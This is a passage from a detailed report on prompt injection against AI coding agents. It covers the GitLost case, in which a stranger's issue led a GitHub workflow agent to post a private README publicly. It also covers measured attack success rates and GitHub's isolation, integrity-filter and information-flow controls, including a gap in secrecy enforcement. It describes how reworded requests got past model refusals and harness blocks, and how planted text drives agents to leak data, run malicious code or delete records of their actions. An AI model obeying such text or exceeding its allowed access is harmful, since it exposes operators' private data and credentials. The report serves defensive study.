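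The agent needed to read the public repository at most. Reading the private README was out of scope, and the agent's comment exfiltrated its contents. The failed trust decision differed slightly from the one in the Pacman case, where a stranger's text gave the agent a new task. Noma's workflow existed to respond to issues, so answering the questions in one was arguably the agent's job, but it wrongly treated the issue's author as entitled to the answers. The request was visible in the issue, so removing hidden text would not have helped.

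Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did. The difference matters because a stranger can open an issue but normally cannot assign one, so an attacker would have to wait for a maintainer or an automated rule to do it. Levi also writes that the attack worked with other triggers. If a workflow started as soon as an issue was opened, the attacker would not need anyone to assign it.

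### Four choices that had to hold together

Levi lists four features of the workflow, and the attack needed all of them. None was simply GitHub's default.

| Feature of the tested workflow | Was it a default? |
|---|---|
| The job starts when someone assigns an issue | No. The workflow's author chooses the event |
| The agent reads the issue's title and body | Not for a stranger's issue on a public repository, which GitHub's current default filter hides |
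| The agent can post a comment | No. The author has to allow comments, which then go to the workflow's own repository by default |
| The agent can read other repositories, public and private | Yes for public repositories, no for private ones |

The second row raises a doubt about the demonstration. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks content by how much its author is trusted. Text from a repository's owners, members and collaborators counts as "approved", and text from newcomers ranks lower. GitHub now automatically requires the "approved" level on public repositories, so a stranger's issue should never reach the agent through its GitHub tools. An issue from one of Noma's own accounts could have passed the same filter.

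It is unclear whether the filter was active in that run, or whether the issue came from an account it would have hidden. The compiled settings that mcp.directory reproduces include a minimum trust level, but only as a placeholder filled in when the job runs. Levi's claim that an attacker need only open an issue and wait therefore holds for workflows that accept text from strangers. Many workflows that respond to the public have to accept it, because the filter would hide most of the bug reports they exist to handle.

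Noma also describes the attacker as "unauthenticated". The attacker needs an ordinary GitHub account to open an issue, but no access to the victim's organisation.

### Where the private access came from

By default, an agentic workflow's GitHub tools can read the repository it runs in and all public repositories. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says the operator must add a personal access token or GitHub App for the tools to read any other private repository. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* already said the same in June 2026, before Noma's disclosure.

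Noma's workflow file requested only read permission for its own repository. That permission could not have given access to the private README, so the researchers must have supplied a second, broader credential. Developers who commented on the demonstration issue identified it as a personal access token that the researchers had created and extended to private repositories. mcp.directory also concludes that the access came from a separately configured credential, but the settings it reproduces don't show which kind.

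The workflow file does not mention this credential, probably because the compiler supplied it. According to GitHub's *Token Reference*, if a repository contains a stored secret with a particular name, the compiler automatically gives it to the GitHub tools. A colleague reviewing the file would see read-only access to one repository and nothing wider.

Suppose the organisation with 200 private repositories also maintains a software library in a public repository. A developer stores an organisation-wide token in that repository for a workflow that compares code across projects. Later, someone adds a second workflow there to answer issues. GitHub's rule gives the second workflow the same token, so it can read all 200 private repositories, even though its author never asked for that access.

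A separate setting limits which repositories the agent may open with its token. If the author leaves it out, the agent may open every repository the token can access. Setting it to the current repository would have blocked the read in Noma's demonstration without any change to the token.

### Why a refusal is a poor access control

The model at first refused to disclose the private file, but disclosed it after a change of wording. Expert Insights reports that the model had refused the same request when the researchers made it in isolation.

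It is less clear which safeguard failed. Levi refers to GitHub's guardrails but describes the model changing its answer instead of refusing, which suggests that the safeguard was the model's own refusal. mcp.directory attributes the failure to a separate detection job that inspects proposed output before anyone can see it. The sources also disagree about the model. The settings list Claude Opus 4.6, while Expert Insights attributes the refusals to GitHub Copilot.

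A conventional access check considers who is asking, what they want to open and what they want to do with it. If an account has no permission to read a private repository, GitHub denies access however the request is worded. A model's refusal depends on the text it reads, and in this attack a stranger wrote much of that text. The file and the agent's permission to open it were the same for the failed request and the successful one.

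The model also had no reliable way to check whether the issue's author was really a vice president of sales. GitHub had a record of which account opened the issue and could have checked whether that account had access to the private repository. This check would have blocked a stranger's request, whatever title the stranger claimed.

An attacker can also retry without limit after a refusal. Levi tested variations until one worked but doesn't report how many he needed, so his demonstration doesn't give an attack success rate. Suppose a model refuses 95% of such requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who opens 20 issues then has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can see which wording failed will probably do better, but 20 strange issues on a public repository might attract a maintainer's attention.

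Refusals are still worth having because they make attacks slower and more conspicuous, but they do not change which repositories the agent can read. If an operator gives the agent access to 200 private repositories and relies on the model to keep them private, outsiders can try to persuade the model to reveal the contents.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory proposed that an agent should never have permissions that the person using it lacks. In GitLost, an agent answering a stranger's issue could then read only what the stranger could read, so the private read would fail even if the model did not recognise the attack. The rule would not have protected GitLab Duo users, who were themselves allowed to open the private code that someone else's text told Duo to fetch. It would also prevent an agent from consulting a private library to diagnose a stranger's bug report, which some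 maintainers may want it to do.

### How it differs from the Pacman attack

The 2025 attack began with a request from the owner, as Willison noted, and by default the owner had to approve each tool call. The GitLost attack required no request or approval from the owner. An event in the repository started the agent, and nobody reviewed what it read or the comment it wrote before the comment was published.

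The possible losses are also larger than in the Pacman case, where the agent used one developer's credential. Companies have a reason to give automated workflows a shared credential covering many teams' repositories, because an agent can often answer questions better with context from related projects. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi says the danger comes from giving an agent organisation-wide permissions while it takes input from the public. His demonstration disclosed only one file from one private repository.

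GitHub had also anticipated this kind of attack. In March 2026, four months before the disclosure, its *Under the hood* (2026) described how a prompt-injected agent could collect credentials and other secrets and post them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first countermeasure was to run the agent in an isolated container with restricted internet access and a gateway in front of its tools.

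These layers worked as designed, but most of them guarded against other routes of attack. The GitHub tools were read-only, so the agent could not alter the private repository but could still read it. The agent posted the private text in a comment, which the workflow allowed, so the network firewall had nothing to block. According to mcp.directory, the detection job was running but let the comment through, and no other setting checked whether an approved comment contained text from a different repository.

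### Whose mistake it was

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* repeats the description. The case for calling it critical is that an outsider could obtain private data through a product that GitHub promotes as safe by default. GitHub advertises "six security layers that prevent agents from leaking private data", and a customer could reasonably expect those layers to stop an agent from posting private code in a public comment.

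The developers who commented on the demonstration issue blamed the operator, arguing that the researchers had chosen to give an agent a token for private repositories and then exposed the agent to the public. One quoted GitHub's advice to limit access to the minimum set of repositories needed. A commenter on Hacker News compared the setup to an ordinary automated job that holds secrets and runs code from strangers' pull requests, a mistake that developers have long known to avoid.

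mcp.directory accepts that the researchers configured the token broadly but points out that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing. It argues that the more useful question is how many organisations have a similar setup, and guesses that the number is "more than zero". No published count exists, and the severity of GitLost depends heavily on the answer.

The operator's choice of credential explains the leak better than a product defect does. Without the extra credential, the agent could not have read the private README, even if the model had followed every word of the issue. The term "critical vulnerability" suggests that every organisation using the product was exposed, but the documented defaults contradict that. Noma sells access controls and monitoring for agents, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as severe.

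But GitHub's design makes the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. A workflow can use a stored token that its file never mentions, and the repository limit then defaults to every repository the token can access. GitHub could change both behaviors without solving prompt injection, for example by requiring each workflow to name its token, or by allowing only the current repository until the author lists others. Some existing workflows would stop working until their authors updated them.

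The two sides disagree less about the remedy. Levi told SC Media that the mitigations rely on isolation, staged review and narrow credentials rather than on filtering out the attack. His critics would presumably accept at least the narrow credentials, since their complaint was that the credentials were too broad.

### GitHub's response

GitHub has made no known public statement about GitLost. Noma reported its findings to GitHub before publication, and SiliconANGLE writes that the details were published with GitHub's knowledge. When mcp.directory published its article, GitHub had released no code fix, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

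Reports conflict on whether GitHub changed its documentation. According to The Next Web, GitHub had not added a note Noma proposed, which would warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. Callahan (2026) claims in *GitLost* that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but doesn't identify the page that changed.

GitHub's documentation supports The Next Web's account. On 22 September 2026, eleven weeks after the disclosure, the page on cross-repository access did not mention GitLost or warn against giving a workflow that reads public issues access to private repositories. It explained the extra credential and the setting that limits repositories. GitHub had already documented the need for the extra credential before the disclosure, so this cannot be the update Callahan describes. GitHub may have added a warning elsewhere, and the date of the general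 advice the commenter quoted is uncertain, but there is no good evidence that GitHub published the note Noma asked for.

### Whether anyone has used it

No report describes an attacker using GitLost against a real organisation, but Microsoft (2026) reported related attacks in June 2026, a month before Noma's disclosure. These were prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose automated workflows used AI agents from several vendors.

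Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text would have missed an issue like Noma's, which looked like routine business correspondence. The agent's reply would be easier to find, because a successful attack leaves private text in a public comment until someone deletes it. An organisation that has run such a workflow can check its agent's past comments for text from its private files.

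## Experiments on how often coding agents follow planted instructions

Researchers showed that the Pacman and GitLost attacks could work, but did not report how often. In 2026, other groups measured attack success rates by running coding agents hundreds or thousands of times against malicious input. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieved its goal, as defined by each study. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the harness, the user's request, and the content and location of the planted text.

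### The user's request

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how asking an agent to install an unfamiliar project, rather than run its tests, affects an attack hidden in the project's files. They took 20 real open-source projects and added code that reads a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sends the file to a server they controlled.

The planted material was code, so the attacker did not need to persuade the agent. The attack worked if the agent ran that code while doing the user's task.

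The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in which the agent could run any command without approval. The researchers counted an attack as successful when their server received the file. They also recorded the alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent flagged the malicious code, warned the user or refused to run it. They used GPT-4o to judge the alerts, and its verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 192 runs.

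The table shows the results for the runs in which the agent had no extra instructions beyond the request.

| Request | Runs | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 159 | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Install and build the project | 162 | 29.6% | 30.9% |
| Add a feature | 160 | 11.9% | 1.2% |
| Fix a bug | 160 | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The last two requests were safer because the agent ran the malicious file less often, not because it was more alert.

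The difference between testing and installing is harder to explain. The agent usually read the malicious file in both cases, in 72.3% of the test runs and 86.4% of the installation runs. Among the runs in which it read the file, the gap in attack success was wider still, at 51.3% for testing and 26.4% for installing. The agent raised an alert in 11.3% of those test runs and 35.7% of those installation runs.

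Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent's task changes how it interprets what it reads. They say an agent installing a project treats configuration files as something to check, while an agent running tests treats test files as something to execute. They compare two runs on axios, a JavaScript networking library. When installing it, the agent noticed a suspicious step in the configuration file and warned the user before running that step. When testing it, the agent read the malicious test file and kept fixing and rerunning tests without comment.

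This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers put the malicious code in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so the location changed along with the request. The code may simply be easier to notice in a configuration file. A cleaner test would keep the code in the same file and change only the request.

The published rates also imply that in about 12 of the 71 successful attacks in the test runs, the agent never opened the malicious file. It ran the test suite, which ran the file's code, so a filter on what the model reads could not have caught those attacks.

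The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Across the full experiment, terse and vague requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, apparently because the agent did less work. In one pair of runs, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the malicious tests.

### The file that holds the planted text

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the same planted text between files. They built ten long coding tasks, each combining two to five exercises from Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line problems. The planted text contained instructions to pursue one of seven harmful goals, and a script checked whether the agent had achieved it. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the text. Every task began with a request to look around the project and skim its documentation, which made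 the agent more likely to read the planted text.

GPT-5.4 followed the planted text 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. They infer this from behaviour and do not claim to have measured trust inside the model. The effect makes some sense, since a README often contains instructions that a developer should follow.

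The average conceals large differences between goals. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rates for five of the seven.

| Goal of the planted text | README | TODO file | Code files | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a list of all the project's files | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add a database query with a security hole | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's list of user accounts | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
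| Write a function that favours certain groups | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Delete the system's list of user accounts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two goals, which resemble ordinary development work, account for nearly all of the effect. Averaging the published rates for the other five goals gives about 2% for documentation and 3% for code and data files. The effect is therefore narrower than the 2.6 suggests. GPT-5.4 followed requests that looked routine much more often when they were in a README, but putting requests that looked dangerous in a README made little difference.

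Planted instructions worked far more often in a tool description than in any file. GPT-5.4 copied the list of user accounts in every run when the researchers put the text in a tool description, compared with 17% of runs when the same text was in the README. MCP servers supply the descriptions of their own tools, so a malicious server could have more influence over an agent than a stranger whose text ends up in the documentation.

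In the coding tasks, the position of the text within a file made little difference. The success rate was 12.6% at the start, 11.1% in the middle and 13.0% at the end. Task length made a larger difference in an additional comparison, where the rate was 23.8% for single exercises and 10.7% for tasks that combined four or five.

### Text that arrives while the agent works

An agent fixing a fault has to read error messages, some of which come from software that another team controls. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls that software. They built a small to-do list application in four programming languages and asked agents to repair a failing test. The test called a service whose error messages contained planted instructions presented as advice on fixing the fault.

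The service was allowed to report its own errors, but it had no authority over the developer's files or credentials. The agent treated a report about the service as permission to act on the developer's machine.

The researchers tried ten goals, including sending a fake login key to a server, installing an unknown package and deleting a record of the agent's actions. They ran each goal 15 times in each of the four languages with each of five models, for 3,000 trials. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of them, or 94.8%. A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the action, not if it just described the action or printed a command.

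The 94.8% rate is a poor guide to how the strongest current models would behave. The five models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Coder and Codestral, most of them small or fairly old. They ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, on an application built for the experiment. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 86.3%.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed only how the planted text reached the agent. The researchers used three of the ten goals and ran 45 trials for each combination of model and delivery route. Each trial's task required the agent to look at the material that contained the text.

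| How the text reached the agent | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log about the current fault | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error message answering the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The low rates for the debugging document are broadly consistent with Guo and colleagues' results for sensitive goals in a README. Fu and colleagues' three goals were collecting account information, sending out a key and changing file permissions, none of which looks like routine work. Agents followed the same requests far more often when the requests arrived as the answer to a problem the agent was trying to solve. Tests that plant text only in files may therefore understate the risk for agents that call outside services.

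Commercial harnesses reduced the attack's success rate but did not stop it. On the Python version of the application, the rate for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products always blocked some goals, including changing file permissions, and never blocked others, including deleting the record of the agent's actions.

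Some of that protection evidently depended on how the requests were phrased. The researchers reworded the planted text for three of the goals that the products had resisted best, without changing what the agent was supposed to do. For the two goals that had a 0% success rate in both products, the rates rose to between 33.3% and 46.7%.

### Differences between models and harnesses

Guo and colleagues also gave the same planted text to seven models in their coding tasks. The attack success rate was 0.0% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 0.6% for GPT-5.6, 12.2% for GPT-5.4, 14.4% for Grok 4.6, 19.0% for GPT-5-mini and 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Which model is used can matter more than which file contains the text. But the Claude models ran in a different harness from the others, which may also have affected the results.

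A rate near zero applies only to the text that the researchers tested. In a separate set of office and travel tasks, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write better attacks against the older GPT-4o, then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4. Three standard attack texts succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.4, while the trained model's attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time across 30 test cases. They did not report the same test against Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so their results don't show how those models would fare against a more determined attacker.

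The harness seems to matter too, but the evidence is weaker. With the same GPT-5.4 model and no extra instructions, Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 22.6% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode also completed fewer of the assigned tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by doing less. The researchers describe Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most resistant combination, at 6.6%. But their results show no completed tasks in its 610 scored runs, which suggests a fault in the setup or scoring and makes the low attack rate hard to interpret.

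### Warnings in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues found that adding security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, barely changed the attack success rate, which was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% with no extra instructions. The alert rate was higher with the rules, at 14.8% compared with 10.5%, but the agent often raised an alert after the malicious code had already run. An alert protects the user only if the harness then stops the action.

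When Fu and colleagues gave the agent a general warning that error messages and tool output might contain unsafe instructions, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that prohibited whole categories of action, such as reading secrets and changing permissions, cut the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%.

The policy also blocked legitimate work. The researchers paired each attack with a harmless request that needed a similar action. Under the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%. Developers would probably switch off a safeguard that made their agent fail four out of five such requests. The same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, but a ban blocks it in both cases.

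### How much planted text is on GitHub

These experiments measure what happens once an agent encounters an attack, while Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub indicates how often that might happen. Of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text they found addressed to AI agents, only 43 (2%) were attacks in issues and pull requests.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
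| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A false bug report asks for the agent's token |

Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for unrelated jobs and 8 tried to falsify its decision about an issue or pull request. One account posted 11 of the 16 unrelated jobs on a single day, asking any agent that worked on its issues to promote the account's repositories. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had read the project's workflow files first.

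Attackers mostly wanted credentials, not source code. A stolen credential can still lead to source code, because whoever holds a token can open the repositories it covers without steering the agent further.

Hidden text addressed to agents rose from 7.0 instances per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Projects' messages to their own agents drove the increase, while attacks showed no clear trend. Attackers could imitate these messages, since anyone who can comment can copy their format. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attack that imitated a project's real messages, and they did not test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a message.

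The attacks in circulation also seem weaker than the ones researchers design. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed HTML comments from the text.

The researchers ran a classifier to find attacks, then removed text copied from project templates. The classifier had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among items the classifier had put in a different category. An organisation that relied on such a classifier alone would greatly overestimate how often attackers target it.

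### From one attempt to a hundred

As in the GitLost example, repeating an attack raises the chance that it works at least once, even when each attempt rarely succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. One planted text that 100 agents read also counts as 100 attempts.

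The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts may not be. A 1% average could arise because one agent in 100 always obeys a particular text and the other 99 never do. An attacker who tried that text 100 times on one randomly chosen agent would then have a 1% chance of success, not 63%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%, as the reworded attacks on Codex and Claude Code show.

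The experiments only partly show which is closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of project, attack and settings once, so their rates cannot show whether a failed attack would work on a second try. Fu and colleagues repeated identical trials and often got mixed results. One attack succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini in 8 of 15 trials, so trying the same text again can help an attacker, at least against that model.

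Small experiments also cannot rule out a 1% success rate. An attack with that rate has about an 86% chance of failing in all of 15 independent trials. If an attack does fail in all 15, its true success rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The 0% results for Codex and Claude Code come from samples of this size.

### Reads that the success rates leave out

None of these success rates is a rate of out-of-scope reads. The table shows what each study counted.

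| Study | What counted | What the study recorded about reads |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Malicious code sent a system file to the researchers' server | Whether the agent read the malicious file |
| Guo and colleagues | The agent achieved the planted goal | Whether the agent read the planted text |
| Fu and colleagues | The agent completed the planted action | Access to a credential as a separate step, but the main rate requires the credential to reach a server |
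| Nakibly and Babo | Hidden text tried to turn someone else's agent against them | Nothing, since the search examined text and not agents' actions |

Suppose planted text tells the agent fixing the billing bug to open the payroll repository and post its code in a public comment. The agent opens the repository, reads ten files and then refuses to post the code. A study that counts only completed leaks would record this as a failed attack, even though the payroll code is now in the prompt and in the session's saved files. A success rate based on leaks can therefore be lower than the rate of out-of-scope reads, and the published results do not show by how much.

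Some of the goals come close to measuring whether an agent reads files outside its task. Guo and colleagues' request for a list of files shows that an agent will explore a project for a stranger, but the list gives only file names, not contents. Copying the list of user accounts involves a file the task did not need, but a program can copy a file without showing it to the model. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the malicious code opened the file and sent it out directly, so the model did not need to see it either.

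To measure out-of-scope reads, researchers would have to define which files and repositories each task requires, log every one the agent opens, and count those the task didn't require. They would also have to run the same tasks without planted text, because agents sometimes read too widely on their own, and those reads shouldn't be attributed to the attacker.

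## GitHub's rules for which repositories an agent may read and where the contents may go

Even the most resistant models in those experiments faced only the attacks the researchers tried, so an operator needs limits that still hold when a model follows planted text. GitHub built Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration, with that need in mind. In its March 2026 design post, GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. GitHub has since added rules about which text the agent may read and, some months later, rules about where private text may go.

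### Containers, credentials and the gateway

An ordinary GitHub Actions job runs everything on one virtual machine, where any process can read the credentials in environment variables and configuration files, so an agent with a command line could find them. GitHub therefore splits the job among containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine.

- The agent's container holds the harness and the tools for working on code, but no credentials for GitHub or the model service.
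- A firewall passes on the agent's web traffic only if the destination is on a list of permitted domains.
- A proxy adds the model service's key to the agent's requests.
- A gateway starts GitHub's MCP server in a further container, keeps its token and relays the agent's tool calls.

The agent still needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine. GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

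Keeping the token in the gateway stops the agent from pasting it into a public comment, which is what the hidden text in the Gemini CLI bug report asked for. But the gateway still uses the token on the agent's behalf, so if the agent requests a file in the payroll repository and the token covers that repository, the gateway fetches the file. The model key has the same weakness, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns operators not to rely on the proxy to tell one program in the agent's container from another.

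GitHub describes three layers of protection. The lowest consists of the virtual machine, the containers and the trusted components that connect them. It should hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code inside the agent's container, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the underlying software or hardware. The middle layer is configuration, which determines what each component can reach and which tokens it receives. The top layer divides the job into stages and controls what passes between them. GitHub acknowledges that an overly permissive configuration defeats the middle layer and that the top layer does not make up for badly assigned permissions. A token for all 200 of a company's private repositories is that kind of mistake, because the agent could read every one of them even if the containers worked perfectly.

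### Writes that wait for the agent to finish

The agent's own job has read-only permissions. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent sends a proposal to a component called safe outputs, which stores it. Nothing appears on GitHub until the agent has exited and the proposal has passed several checks.

Some of the checks are fixed rules. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of write to allow and how many, for example three pull requests per run, so an agent that obeys an attacker cannot flood a project. Other rules remove credentials and any links to domains the author hasn't approved. A second AI agent, run in a separate job, then looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It cannot write to GitHub and sees only the proposals and the original prompt. If it finds no threat, further jobs carry out the proposals, each job with only the write permission it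 needs.

These checks are better suited to catching credentials, which often have a recognisable format, than ordinary payroll code, which looks much like any other code. The reviewer might flag payroll code as out of place in a reply to a stranger, but it normally runs on the same AI engine as the agent it is checking, and it reads text that the stranger may have influenced.

An author can also set the reviewer to warn instead of block. In an example from the discussion under GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request in the repository where GitHub develops Agentic Workflows, the detection step failed to produce a result. The workflow opened a new pull request anyway, with a notice that a person had to review it. GitHub is still revising this part of the system, and published version 1.29.8 of its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) as a working draft on 1 October 2026.

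### Which repositories the agent may read

A workflow's author can list the repositories that the agent's GitHub tools may open, either by name or by a pattern, such as every repository under one owner. The author can also use "current", for the repository where the workflow runs, or "public", for public repositories. The default is "all", which allows everything the token can open.

The agent can read only the repositories that the token can open and the author allows. For the billing bug, the token might open all 200 private repositories, but if the author allows only the billing repository and a shared library, the agent can read just those two. If the author also allows a repository that the token can't open, GitHub refuses the gateway's request for it. This is why GitHub Next says that filtering can narrow access but never expand it.

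The list serves the same purpose as an instruction restricting the agent to the billing repository, but it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The gateway enforces the list, and the agent has no token that would let it bypass the gateway. The gateway also inspects GitHub's responses, so it can remove individual items from them.

The token still covers all 200 repositories, however, so a careless pattern can expose them again. A pattern that matches everything under one owner also allows any repository the owner creates later. A narrower token would still limit the agent's access if someone wrote the list badly.

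### Whose text the agent may read

The second control filters text by how much GitHub trusts its source. The gateway assigns an integrity level to each issue, comment, pull request or commit.

| Level | What has this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators; everything in a private repository; trusted bots |
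| Unapproved | Text from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including text from people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text from users whom the operator has blocked |

The author sets the minimum at any of the first four levels. The gateway removes anything below that level before the model sees the response, and always removes blocked users' text. Suppose a public repository has 50 open issues, of which outsiders wrote 30. With the minimum at "approved", an agent that requests the list receives 20. According to GitHub, the agent simply gets a shorter list, although the gateway logs each removal. An agent looking for duplicate bug reports could miss the original without knowing that anything was hidden.

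On public repositories, the minimum is "approved" unless the author changes it. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), this default replaced the automatic use of lockdown mode in version 0.60.0, released on 17 March. Private repositories have no automatic minimum.

Maintainers can make exceptions by listing a contractor as a trusted user, or by putting a label such as "human-reviewed" on a stranger's issue to raise it to "approved". Another kind of label lowers an item to "none". If the settings conflict, a block overrides everything else and a lowering label overrides a raising one.

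These levels record who wrote or accepted a text, so GitHub doesn't need to judge what the text means. An attacker cannot raise an issue's level by rewording it, which is a large advantage over a classifier. But the filter doesn't catch maintainers' mistakes. A stranger's edit to the README gets the highest level once a maintainer merges it, even if the maintainer overlooked an instruction hidden in it. GitHub Next points out that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can also write approved comments.

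Treating everything in a private repository as approved is more questionable. The labels GitHub added to its MCP server in May mark all issue text as untrusted, even in private repositories. That seems the safer assumption for a company that copies customers' emails into private issues, because strangers wrote those emails.

This filter covers only what the GitHub tools return, so it does not apply to the error message from a failing test, which the agent sees when it runs a command. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, an error message was the most effective place for planted text. The title and body of the issue that triggered a workflow can also bypass the filter, because GitHub can put them directly into the agent's prompt. *Security Architecture* describes a check of the user's role before the workflow starts, followed by a cleaning step that neutralises HTML tags, removes links to untrusted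 domains and cuts very long text. If the workflow's author lets strangers start it, a request in plain English would survive the cleaning.

### The flow rules

The integrity levels are the visible part of a more general system called decentralised information flow control. Every piece of data has a secrecy label and an integrity label, and so does the agent. The secrecy label contains a tag for each restricted source, such as a private repository. The integrity label on a piece of data contains tags that show how far someone has vouched for it, while the agent's integrity label sets the minimum for anything it reads.

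Write S(x) for the secrecy label of x and I(x) for its integrity label. An agent *a* may read a resource *r* only if both of these hold:

- S(r) ⊆ S(a), meaning that the agent's secrecy label includes every secrecy tag on the resource
- I(a) ⊆ I(r), meaning that the resource has every integrity tag the agent requires

It may write to a destination *d* only if both of these hold:

- S(a) ⊆ S(d), meaning that the destination carries every secrecy tag the agent does
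- I(d) ⊆ I(a), meaning that the destination requires no integrity tag the agent lacks

The two secrecy conditions keep private text from moving to less restricted places. The two integrity conditions keep an agent from reading text that nobody has vouched for, and keep an agent that does accept such text from writing to places where people expect more trustworthy content.

Suppose a company has a private payroll repository and a public library. An agent has the secrecy label {payroll} and the integrity label {approved}. This example uses only one integrity tag, "approved".

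| The agent tries to | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payroll file | {payroll} ⊆ {payroll}, true | {approved} ⊆ {approved}, true | Allowed |
| Read a maintainer's issue on the library | ∅ ⊆ {payroll}, true | {approved} ⊆ {approved}, true | Allowed |
| Read a stranger's issue on the library | ∅ ⊆ {payroll}, true | {approved} ⊆ ∅, false | Filtered out |
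| Comment on a payroll issue | {payroll} ⊆ {payroll}, true | {approved} ⊆ {approved}, true | Allowed |
| Comment on a library issue | {payroll} ⊆ ∅, false | ∅ ⊆ {approved}, true | Refused |

The rule compares sets of labels, and the result does not depend on what the comment says, so persuasive text cannot change it. The rule therefore also blocks harmless comments. The agent cannot comment on the library issue even if its comment has nothing to do with payroll.

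GitHub uses a guard for each service to assign the tags and a reference monitor to compare them. The guard for GitHub, for instance, treats a collaborator's comment as approved. The monitor treats tags as meaningless strings, so GitHub could add a guard for another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, without changing the monitor. The monitor is simple enough to check thoroughly, but it will enforce the wrong rule if a guard assigns the wrong tag.

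### Secrecy labels that blocked nothing

When Agentic Workflows entered public preview on 11 June 2026, GitHub (2026) promoted it as "security-first by design", citing the integrity filter, the container and firewall, and output checks. But the system enforced only the integrity half of its flow rules. GitHub Next stated by 19 June that the system "tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows", and that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories. For example, the guard would tag a payroll file as private, but the agent could still post the file's contents publicly.

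The gateway's documentation suggests why. In the version of GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) published on 28 April, each output channel had a list of secrecy tags it would accept, which GitHub filled in automatically from the repositories the agent could read. If the author let the agent read payroll, the channel accepted the payroll tag, and under the default setting, "all", it accepted every tag.

GitHub derived the destination's label from the agent's reading permissions, so the condition S(a) ⊆ S(d) always held and the agent could send out anything it could read. The label should have depended on who could read the destination. Everyone can read a comment on a public issue, so the correct label for that destination was the empty set.

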